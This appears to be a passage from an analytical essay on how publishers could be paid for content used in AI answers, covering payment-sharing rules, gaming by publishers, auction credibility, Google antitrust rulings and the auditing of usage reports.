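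Equal sharing favors opinion over reporting. An average of 35.1 publishers carried each cited news block, compared with 5.6 for each block of commentary, so a publisher that breaks an important story splits the payment with everyone who repeats it. One premium outlet received 0.62% of the money under equal sharing and 4.70% under first publication. But first publication left 34.6% of the contributing publishers with nothing, which gives them little reason to join. The gain for premium publishers went entirely to American outlets, while the share of international ones fell slightly.

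The test covers a single, heavily reported story, which probably had more duplication than most. Mobius and colleagues also had no prices, so they could compute only each publisher's share, not how much money it would receive. Eight of the 15 authors work at Microsoft or its research division. Microsoft announced its own marketplace for publishers' content in February 2026, and because it runs a search engine, it is well placed to build the kind of full index that the paper recommends.

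### False identities

MaxShapley's full title mentions incentive-compatible search, but the algorithm's guarantee, that it computes exact Shapley values, is about fairness. Publishers don't report their costs to either MaxShapley or the marketplace, so they have no bid to misstate. However, their payments depend on other things they control, including how many sites they run, the publication times they display and how they word their articles. If these count as reports, the payment rules are not incentive-compatible in the strict sense.

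Under equal sharing, a publisher can increase its payment by publishing the same fact on more than one domain. If two publishers report a fact, each gets half the payment. If one of them also publishes it on a second domain, three domains share the payment and that publisher collects 2/3. More generally, a publisher with k domains that shares a fact with n − 1 others gets k/(n − 1 + k). A second domain therefore almost doubles a publisher's income from widely reported facts. For a fact with 22 publishers, it raises the share from 4.5% to 8.7%.

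*A Marketplace for Data* uses the same 2/3 to argue against the plain Shapley value for goods that anyone can copy. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that if sources have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing new, a participant paid by Shapley value never loses by splitting into two identities, and may gain. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), two parties supplied images of digits to train a classifier. As one party added up to four copies of its own data, its combined Shapley value rose and the other party's fell. The researchers removed this gain by changing how they measured the value of a set of data.

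The other two block rules are less vulnerable to sources that add domains. In the example with A, B and C, a second domain would earn B nothing more under first publication, since B would still be late. Under the completer rule, a second domain would leave B at 2 cents and reduce C's payment from 8 cents to 6, because C's two domains could replace each other.

Mobius and colleagues' index counts a block once per publisher, however many articles repeat it, so a publisher can't earn more by repeating itself on one site. However, the index identifies publishers by domain, and 16 outlet names in the data already appear under two or more domains. A marketplace could pay verified owners instead, but it would then need to detect companies that hide a common owner.

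Music-streaming platforms have more experience with false identities. In September 2024, US authorities charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using more than a thousand bot accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The scheme allegedly earned over $10 million in royalties. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) defines three protections against such schemes. A rule is fraud-proof if nobody can profit by paying for fake users, bribery-proof if nobody can profit by paying real users to change what they play, and Sybil-proof if artists can't gain by splitting or merging their identities.

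The usual streaming rule pools all subscription fees and divides them among artists in proportion to their plays. It fails the first two tests. In a hypothetical example that ignores the platform's cut, 100 subscribers pay $1 each and play ten songs each. A fraudster opens one more account for $1 and plays their own songs 1,000 times. Half of all plays are now fake, so the fraudster collects half of the $101 pool, or $50.50. Ghosh and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the platform divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. The fraudster then gets back at most their own $1.

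An AI company could likewise divide each subscriber's fee among the sources of that subscriber's answers. A publisher would then have nothing to gain by asking the company's chatbot thousands of questions about its own articles. The company would still need another rule for people who use the chatbot for free.

### Timestamps, copies and inventions

The first-publication rule rewards the source that appears to have published earliest. In Mobius and colleagues' data, only 33.3% of premium publishers' pages and 58.4% of other pages had an exact publication time. When a page gave only a date, the crawler recorded midnight, so an afternoon article could be treated as earlier than one published at 9 a.m. the same day. A publisher could exploit this by leaving out the time. One specialized information site ranked 95th under equal sharing and fourth under first publication, but the researchers doubt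 that it was really first and suspect that its timestamps are inaccurate.

Treating all articles from the same day as ties would remove that advantage, but it would also pay anyone who copied the story before midnight. Even with accurate times, the index can't distinguish a copier from a newsroom that investigated the same story independently and published an hour later. A newsroom that expects to earn nothing for coming second also has a reason to publish before checking its facts.

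Publishers can also try to keep the index from recognizing a copy. If B rewords the shared fact so that the index treats it as a new block, and the answer cites B's version, B receives 6 cents under all three rules. Mobius and colleagues consider the completer rule especially vulnerable because it pays so much for exclusive blocks. Under that rule, publishers with an exclusive block in an answer collected 66.3% of all payments.

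Invented facts are a more serious problem, because whoever makes one up is both its first and its only publisher. The index records who published a claim but not whether it is true, and none of the three rules takes accuracy into account. Fabricated news may be a tiny part of what people read, as Mobius and colleagues argue, but people haven't previously been able to collect a payment for each invented fact that an AI system cites.

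### Writing to please the scorer

Publishers already rewrite pages to increase their chance of being cited in AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimization. If citations bring in money, they will have more reason to do so. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated repeated rewriting in a test with shopping questions. A supplier rewrote its pages five times with an optimization tool, while the platform warned its model about manipulation. After the first few rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals and had accumulated claims the originals didn't support. The answers also became less useful.

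As a defense, Xu and colleagues suggest rewarding useful rewrites as well as penalizing suspicious ones. The platform compares each page before and after a rewrite and calculates

suspicion − λ × min(cap, credit per claim × number of supported claims),

where λ sets the strength of the reward. It then lists the pages with the lowest results first when it gives them to the model. In their example, a page about earbuds earns credit for bringing out the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, all of which the original page mentioned. It earns none for adding "expert-recommended" or "industry-leading". Across three sets of questions, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points on a score that combines resistance to manipulation with usefulness.

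The method checks a rewrite only against the earlier version of the same page. It can therefore give credit for a false claim in the original, and it cannot distinguish a true fact that a reporter has just discovered from an invented one. Xu and colleagues call their approach incentive-compatible, but their proof covers only small changes near a stable point. This is a much weaker result than showing that honesty is the best strategy whatever the other participants do.

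Publishers competing for credit may never settle on a stable set of pages. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers that move their pages closer to the AI system's answer to gain credit, with a penalty that grows as they move away from what they originally wrote. The answer moves too, because it is partly an average of the pages. If only the closest page gets credit, there may be no set of pages that every publisher is content with, and they can keep rewriting forever. Rules that spread the credit gradually usually led to a stable outcome in simulations, but only a narrow family of rules guarantees one. Some stable rules produced much lower welfare than unstable ones, so stability isn't always desirable.

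### Paying for content that doesn't exist yet

A payment rule can lead every publisher to bid honestly and still may give none of them a reason to write anything. Suppose a newsroom spends $100 to uncover a fact, 21 other publishers copy it at no cost, and AI companies would pay $1,000 in total to use it. In a reverse second-price auction, all 22 would honestly offer the fact for nothing, so the price would be zero. Splitting the $1,000 equally would bring the newsroom about $45, less than half of what it spent. Paying only the first to publish would bring it the full $1,000. Mobius and colleagues don't model how publishers decide what to invest in, but several other researchers do.

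Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, a paper written mostly at Google Research, consider a platform that has a fixed budget B and wants creators to contribute. Each creator privately knows its cost and decides whether to take part. The researchers regard VCG-type schemes as often impractical at scale, so the platform collects no bids. Instead, it pays each creator in proportion to what the collection would lose without that creator:

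payment to i = B × [v(everyone taking part) − v(everyone except i)]/v(everyone taking part).

They prove that if creators join or leave one at a time whenever this benefits them, their decisions always settle. If each cost is small compared with the budget, the platform then gets at least about half the value it could have bought had it known all the costs. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. If the platform pays by Shapley value instead, sometimes no combination of decisions is stable.

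These results assume diminishing returns, so they don't cover facts that are useful only in combination. Under the payment rule, two publishers with the same content both get nothing if they both take part, because neither adds anything to what the other provides. This discourages publishers from duplicating their own content on a second domain, but a copier could wipe out the original publisher's payment without earning anything itself.

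Creators may also decide to withhold what they have. In a model by Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, creators compete for attention with an AI system that their own content improves. The platform returns a fraction ρ of the AI system's revenue to creators, in proportion to the quality of what they share. A creator with quality xᵢ does best by sharing everything if

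ρ > xᵢ/(total quality + α × quality shared by others),

where α measures how well the AI system uses what it gets. Otherwise, it does best by sharing nothing. The creators with the most to offer need the highest payments, because withholding their work weakens a strong competitor.

Suppose three creators have qualities of 6, 3 and 1, and α is 1. If everyone else shares, they need the platform to return 43%, 18% and 5% of its AI revenue, respectively. If the platform returns 20%, the largest creator withholds its content. This raises the share the middle creator needs from 18% to 27%, so it withholds as well, and only the smallest still shares.

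Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, finds a similar pattern for publishers that can block AI crawlers. Suppose the best publisher would earn $100 from visitors if it stayed open to crawlers, or $60 from subscriptions and licensing if it blocked them, and blocking costs any publisher $10. If AI answers absorb 80% of the visitors' value, the best publisher earns $20 by staying open and $50 by blocking. A publisher a quarter as good earns $5 either way. Every publisher better than that blocks, so crawlers can reach only the weakest part of the web. In the model, if AI companies keep too large a share of the value, new content no longer replaces what goes out of date, and the open web eventually disappears. A company that cares only about the quality of today's answers can cross this threshold, and competition among AI companies pushes them toward it. Paying publishers would counter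 this by returning part of the value to them.

The intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose as a bargaining agent for creators would also divide the royalties, using weights related to the Shapley value. Each creator would receive a fixed amount plus a payment that rises with effort, and original work would earn in proportion to what it contributes. In their model, this gives creators the right incentives to produce good content. But the intermediary has to know how much effort each creator makes, and creators paid for effort have a reason to exaggerate it.

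## Whether those who depend on a payment can check it

Whoever calculates a payment can cheat. Suppose two advertisers bid $10 and $7 in a second-price auction, so the winner should pay $7. If the operator invents a third bid of $9.50, the winner pays $9.50 and can't tell that the bid was fake, because a real rival could have bid that much.

The second-price auction is not credible, meaning that its operator can profit by breaking the announced rule in ways the bidders would not notice.

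### The auction trilemma

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, imagine an operator that talks to each bidder separately. Each bidder sees only its own messages with the operator, whether it gets the item, and what it pays. The operator can break the rules without being detected if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules with different rivals.

A Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions described receiving high mail bids from an elderly customer and charging the full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids, known as chandelier bids.

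Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes the seller's expected revenue can have any two of the properties in the table, but not all three. The basic version of this trilemma assumes that only the winner pays, and that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, which has to meet a regularity condition.

| Auction, with the best minimum price | One round of sealed bids | Truthful | Credible |
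| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction avoids the problem because the winner pays its own bid, which it already knows. An invented rival can't change that amount, and the operator would only lose money by letting a lower bidder win.

An ascending auction is credible for a different reason, which is that an operator who fakes a rival's bid risks losing the sale. In a constructed example, bidders' values are spread evenly between $0 and $12, which makes $6 the best minimum price. The operator raises the price until one of two bidders drops out at $7, and the other should then get the item for $7. The operator could pretend that the rival is still bidding and continue to $9.50. But it knows only that the remaining bidder's value is between $7 and $12, so there is a 50% chance that this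 bidder quits first and nobody buys. Average revenue would fall from $7 to $4.75. In a sealed auction with a top bid of $10, the operator has already seen that bid and could charge $9.50 without risking the sale.

Ad auctions last milliseconds, which rules out most formats with several rounds. An ad exchange therefore has to choose between a truthful auction and a credible one.

Cryptography may offer a way around this choice. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes the deferred-revelation auction, which Ferreira and Weinberg designed for a blockchain and Chitra and co-authors extended to any public broadcast channel. Bidders publish sealed bids and open them later, so an operator who wanted to submit a fake bid would have to commit to it before seeing the real ones. Under a condition on how values are distributed, the auction is truthful, credible and revenue-maximizing.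 But it needs a second round of messages and gives up the private communication that Akbarpour and Li assume.

First-price auctions aren't always credible either. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller for whom giving up the item has a cost that bidders can't see, such as a website that could otherwise use the ad space to promote its own subscriptions. The seller's best minimum price then depends on that hidden cost. If these costs vary enough, no revenue-maximizing auction with a single sealed round is credible.

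### Why display advertising moved to first-price auctions

Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions in 2019, and its AdSense program followed for some ads in 2021. People in the industry have attributed the move to revenue, transparency and a change in how publishers collect bids.

The revenue explanation starts with the gap between the two highest bids. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) reports that publishers often saw a large gap, sometimes as much as 70%. Exchanges and their partners tried to capture some of this gap with price floors. A hard floor is an ordinary minimum price. A soft floor turns a second-price auction into a first-price one when all bids are below it. If the bids are $10 and $7, the winner pays $9 with a soft floor of $9, and its full $10 with a soft floor of $12.

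Some of this software moved the floors automatically in real time. Advertisers suspected that it set them after the bids arrived, just below the highest one. A floor of $9.50 would then have the same effect as the invented bid of $9.50. An advertiser could have checked this only by comparing its data with the publisher's. Under a first-price rule, the winner at least knows that it will pay what it bid, so the arguments about transparency and revenue partly overlapped.

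The third explanation is header bidding, in which a publisher asks many exchanges for offers at once, as Prebid does. In a hypothetical example, one exchange receives bids of $10 and $7, and another receives $8 and $7.50. If both run second-price auctions and pass the resulting prices to the publisher, the publisher compares $7 with $7.50. The $8 bidder gets the space, although another advertiser was willing to pay $10. If both exchanges run first-price auctions, they pass on $10 and $8, and the $10 bidder wins. Running a second-price auction in each exchange therefore isn't equivalent to running one across all of them.

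Goke and colleagues studied four groups of publishers that changed auction format on Xandr's exchange between 2017 and 2020, and compared them with publishers that had not yet switched. The average price per impression jumped by 25% to 70% after the switch, but for the last three groups to switch, the increase tended to disappear within 30 to 60 days. A different statistical method gave broadly similar results, except that the jump for the final group was no longer significant.

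The likely reason is that advertisers kept bidding close to their values at first. If the $10 bidder keeps bidding $10 after the switch, the price rises 43%, from $7 to $10. Once the bidder learns to bid less, the price falls back. In three of the four cases, prices rose less for advertisers that used the exchange's own bidding algorithm, which seems to have adjusted faster. In another study that Goke and colleagues cite, bids for about half the ads at one publisher were still too high three months after a switch.

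Goke and colleagues had daily totals rather than individual bids, so they inferred the change in bidding from prices. They also left out publishers that used header bidding, where the case for first-price auctions was strongest. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the effect of a format change is hard to measure in general, because economic conditions change at the same time and exchanges don't know advertisers' true values. The evidence suggests that first-price auctions did little for publishers' revenue in the long run, but it is less informative about whether they restored trust.

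### Google's auctions in court

Two US antitrust cases have shown how much an operator can change without its customers noticing. In the first, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The court treated Google's changes to its ad auctions as evidence that it had the power to raise prices.

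Google ranks search ads by a score based partly on the bid and the predicted click rate, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up's score. Mehta's opinion describes several adjustments, or "pricing knobs", that raised this price. One, called squashing, brought the runner-up's score closer to the winner's. In a hypothetical example, the winner bids $10 per click with a predicted click rate of 4%, and the runner-up bids $7 with a rate of 2%. The winner pays $7 × 2/4, or $3.50. If Google treats the runner-up's rate as 3%, the winner pays $5.25. Another adjustment sometimes swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, which gave the leading advertiser a reason to bid more.

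Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, testified that changes to the auctions could have raised prices by 5% for a typical advertiser, and that the company tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. Google argued that higher prices reflected higher value because its ads had also improved. Squashing isn't what Akbarpour and Li mean by breaking the rules, because Google never published its exact formula. But an advertiser charged $5.25 couldn't tell whether squashing had raised the price, just as it couldn't have detected an invented bid, because a stronger competitor could have led to the same price.

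In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its search text ad auctions, so that it couldn't quietly raise prices by adjusting the auctions. The ruling did not require Google to give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches. Advertisers can therefore learn that a rule has changed, but they can't recompute what they paid for a click. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February.

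The second case concerned the software that publishers use to sell display ads. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two products together. One practice at issue was Last Look, which let Google's exchange see the best offer from header bidding before bidding itself. If that offer was $7, Google's exchange could win with $7.01. Google gave up Last Look when it moved to first-price auctions in 2019, but it also stopped publishers from setting higher price floors for its exchange than for others.

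Google said that publishers have many options and choose its tools because they are simple, affordable and effective. It also pointed out that Brinkema had rejected the government's claim about tools for advertisers. At a hearing on remedies in September 2025, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its exchange and publish the code that decides the final auction in its ad server. Google opposed a sale and offered to make its exchange work better with competing software. Of these proposals, publishing the code would address credibility most directly, because publishers could then compare the auction's results with its rule.

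A separate lawsuit by Texas and other states describes a program called Project Bernanke. The states allege that when the two highest bids came through Google's own buying tool, Google sometimes charged the winning advertiser the second-highest bid but paid the publisher according to the third-highest. With bids of $10, $7 and $4, the advertiser would pay $7 and the publisher would get $4, before fees. According to the states, Google put the difference into a pool and used it to raise bids in other auctions. Google has said that the lawsuit misrepresents its advertising business.

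Akbarpour and Li use a similar example to show that a middleman can cheat even with a posted price. A seller tells the middleman its price, and the middleman is supposed to pass it on to the buyer for a 10% commission. The middleman can instead quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. The buyer and seller won't notice unless they compare what one paid with what the other received.

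### Charges per access

In pay per crawl, the publisher and the crawler's operator could compare the publisher's records with the operator's bill, since both know the price and Cloudflare records each charge. Cloudflare says crawlers in the program can also generate audit logs, and it described a single charge at the end of each day during the private beta. If the publisher's records show 1,000 paid fetches at one cent each, Cloudflare should have billed the operator $10.

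Both sides also need to know who made each request. Cloudflare requires signatures that stop anyone from impersonating a paying crawler and make it hard for the crawler's operator to deny a fetch later.

A publisher's own log may still be incomplete. Networks like Cloudflare's can answer a request from a stored copy, so the request never reaches the publisher's server. The Monetization Gateway, Cloudflare's newer product for charging software agents, moves metering and settlement off the publisher's server altogether, which Lohe and colleagues present as an advantage. This saves the publisher from building a billing system, but the company handling the money then keeps the main record of what buyers owe.

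The log does not record what happens after the fetch. If an AI company fetches an article once for one cent, stores it and uses it in 5,000 answers, the publisher can verify the one-cent payment but has no record of those uses.

### Charges per use

Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced a beta version of a product that would pay for those 5,000 uses. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles billing, payouts and reporting. Cloudflare can see the fetch because the request passes through its network, but it can't see the answers because the AI company produces them on its own computers.

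Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) introduced a marketplace in which publishers set licensing terms and AI companies pay for what Microsoft calls delivered value. Microsoft designed it with publishers including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Vox Media, and first used their content in its own assistant, Copilot. Yahoo was among the first outside buyers. Publishers receive reports on how buyers used and valued their content.

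Google's AI contribution pilot pays for content that contributes significantly to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. According to Google's documentation, as Rijo describes it, a page earns money only if it shapes the text while the model is writing. A page earns nothing if it merely confirms a fact or if Google links to it after the model has finished. Publishers therefore can't tell from a link in an answer whether Google owes them money.

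| Program | What counts | Who counts | What the publisher sees | What an audit would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare's pay per crawl | Each paid fetch | Cloudflare | Requests and charges | Cloudflare's records and the crawler's |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Use | Each reported use | The AI company | Reports through Cloudflare | The AI company's records of its answers |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Delivered value | The marketplace, which Microsoft runs | Usage reports | Buyers' records and Microsoft's definition of value |
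| Google's pilot | Significant contributions to an answer | Google | A monthly earnings figure, with some history | Google's records and its test of significance |

Google gives publishers the least information for checking their payments. Davies and Guaglione report that participants see their earnings in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, without details of how Google calculates them. The amounts change from month to month, and some recipients told The Information that they had no idea why. One later participant had received about $50,000 to $60,000 in total, while several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months. Participants cannot check whether these differences accurately reflect how much each site contributed.

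Google describes the program as an early pilot for learning how best to reward high-quality content. Its early stage is a reasonable defense of an imperfect formula, but it doesn't explain why publishers can't see how often Google counted their pages. Several larger publishers, hoping for a better offer, have declined to join.

Publishers with direct deals often know little more. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* finds that they negotiate without knowing how AI companies use their content, how often, or with what commercial effect. A fixed annual fee at least doesn't depend on a count that could be wrong, but when the contract comes up for renewal, only the AI company knows what the content was worth.

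### The gain from under-reporting

If the rate is a hundredth of a cent per use, the AI company owes 50 cents for the article it fetched once and used 5,000 times. If it reports only 3,000 uses, it pays 30 cents and keeps the other 20. The publisher sees one fetch and a report of 3,000 uses. An honest company would have sent the same report if people had asked fewer questions, so the low number has an innocent explanation, as the invented bid of $9.50 did.

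In an auction, the publisher could avoid such problems by switching to a first-price rule, because bidders know their own bids. This doesn't work for payments from AI companies, because Akbarpour and Li assume that each participant can see whether it got the item, and a publisher can't see whether an AI company used its article. Even a fixed amount per use, the simplest rule, isn't credible when the payer supplies the count.

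An audit can make honest reports worthwhile if the penalty is large enough. Let r be the rate per use, d the chance that an audit catches a hidden use and F the penalty for each one it catches. Hiding a use is profitable if

r > d × F.

If auditors check one use in a hundred, the penalty has to be at least 100 times the rate, or one cent per hidden use in the example. Without audits, no penalty is large enough to deter under-reporting. An AI company may still report honestly to protect its reputation or to keep publishers in the program. There is no public evidence that any company has under-reported, but publishers have little means of producing such evidence.

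A publisher can ask the chatbot questions that should lead it to cite the article, then check whether those answers appear in the report. If the company leaves out 40% of uses at random, the chance that ten known uses all appear is only 0.6%. If it leaves out 5%, the chance is 60%, and the publisher would need 59 known uses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The check works only if the report lists individual uses. The publisher can't tell from a monthly total, like the one Google provides, whether a particular answer is missing.

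The check also doesn't work for uses that leave no visible trace, such as a page that shapes an answer without a link. An AI company that recognized the test questions could report its use of pages correctly for those questions and hide other uses.

### Inflated use

A publisher can test the report by asking a chatbot about its own articles ten times, though this also generates payments to itself. Using a bot to ask 100,000 times is fraud. At a hundredth of a cent per use, the bot would earn only $10, but at one cent it would earn $1,000, and the AI company would also pay to generate the answers.

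AI companies therefore have a good reason to exclude suspicious questions from their reports. But this gives a dishonest company another innocent explanation when a publisher complains that its test questions are missing, because the company can say it took them for fake traffic. If the company reveals exactly how it detects fakes, fraudsters can avoid detection, but if it keeps the method secret, publishers have to trust the company.

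Charging per access has a milder version of the problem. A publisher could split one article over several pages or mark unchanged pages as new, so that crawlers fetch and pay for more pages. Cloudflare is well placed to detect the second trick because it can tell which pages have changed. It is also developing signals that would let crawlers skip unchanged pages. These would reduce the waste that Conroy describes, but each skipped fetch would also mean one fewer payment and one fewer entry in the publisher's log.

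Advertising has fought fake traffic for much longer and has only partly succeeded. PPC Land cites data from the Association of National Advertisers showing that only 41% of automated ad spending reaches impressions that are genuine, measurable and viewable. The other 59% includes more than fraud, because an ad that nobody could see may have been an honest mistake. The data still suggests that outside measurement won't eliminate fake traffic in the content market.

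### Who measures the measurers

An outside company could check an AI company's reports against its internal records by taking a random sample of answers, listing the pages that the system retrieved for each one and confirming that the reports include them. To stop the AI company from editing its records before the audit, the two sides could borrow an idea from the deferred-revelation auction and have the AI company publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal users' questions, but an altered log would no longer match it. The AI company could still leave uses out of the log from the start, so auditors would also need test questions.

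Auditing works best if the contract pays for something simple, such as each retrieval of a page for an answer. Google's test of significance would be much harder to audit, because two honest graders can disagree about how much a page contributed. Rules that divide payments by a language model's scores have the same problem.

Auditors and intermediaries have their own interests. In advertising, PPC Land reports that the largest selling platforms have more than one route to 46% of the publisher domains they connect to. The same ad space can then enter an auction more than once, and the buyer's software has no built-in way to recognize the duplicate. Buyers and publishers bear the cost, while some intermediaries gain from the extra routes. Advertising agencies, publishers and technology companies formed a council in April 2026 to deal with the problem, but its members don't all want the same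 solution.

Cloudflare's interests are mixed. It takes a commission on pay per crawl, and if it does the same on Pay Per Use, it will lose money whenever an AI company under-reports. But it also needs AI companies to join, which gives it a reason not to be too strict with them. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that Cloudflare's chief executive said OpenAI pays for hints about when pages change. An intermediary that sells such hints has AI companies as customers, even if it presents itself as the publishers' agent.

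According to the same article, websites may charge less to agents that explain why they are visiting. That explanation is another report that is hard to check, and an agent can give whichever reason gets it the lowest price.

Microsoft has a more direct conflict of interest because Copilot buys content in the marketplace that Microsoft runs. If Microsoft undercounts Copilot's uses of content, it saves money, and if it counts competitors' uses more strictly than its own, it gains an advantage over them. As a buyer, it also has information that publishers lack. Microsoft says its tests show that premium content meaningfully improves Copilot's answers, but it hasn't published the size of the improvement, which would help publishers negotiate a price.

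Google has even more roles, since it produces the answers, judges the contributions and sets the payments. An independent auditor would help in each case, but whoever hires the auditor can also replace it. Publishers would have more reason to trust an auditor that they and the AI companies chose and paid for together.

### The checkable charge and the useful one

Conroy objects that charges per access measure the wrong thing. A hypothetical comparison of two articles supports this objection. A crawler fetches article A once, and answers use it 5,000 times. The crawler fetches article B 50 times, but no answer uses it.

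| | Article A | Article B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One cent per fetch | 1 cent | 50 cents |
| A hundredth of a cent per use, reported honestly | 50 cents | 0 |
| The same rate, with half the uses reported | 25 cents | 0 |

The AI company pays roughly the same total under the first two rules, but paying per fetch sends the money to the wrong publisher. A company that pays per use and hides half its uses still pays A's publisher far more than it would per fetch. A's publisher would do worse only if the company reported fewer than 100 of the 5,000 uses.

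If a company under-reports every publisher's uses by the same proportion, each publisher's share of the total stays correct, and publishers as a group could make up the loss by negotiating a higher rate. But if it hides uses selectively, for example those from the most expensive publishers, the payments no longer reflect which articles are valuable. Charges per fetch have the same defect, but publishers can at least check them.

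But a price per fetch can vary from page to page. An AI company that expects to use A 5,000 times, at a value of at least a hundredth of a cent each time, should be willing to pay 50 cents for the copy. Neither side knows in advance how often people will ask about the subject, though, and the publisher knows less than the AI company. A charge per fetch therefore requires predicting future uses instead of counting past ones. Prediction errors may largely cancel out for a publisher with thousands of articles, but systematic under-reporting of uses wouldn't.

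The conflict also disappears if the AI system fetches the page anew for each question, because the publisher can see each fetch, and a fetch is then nearly the same event as a use. You.com's test comes close to this, with agents paying for a piece of premium content when they need it. But fetches triggered by a user's request made up only 2% of AI bot activity in September 2025, according to Cloudflare data that PPC Land cites.

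A contract could require a new fetch for each answer, though this would increase traffic. The publisher would then have to check that the AI company isn't reusing stored copies. It could change a small detail on the page from time to time and see which version the chatbot gives. For companies that do store pages, a contract could combine a charge for each fetch with a payment for each reported use, so that a false report would put only part of the publisher's income at risk.
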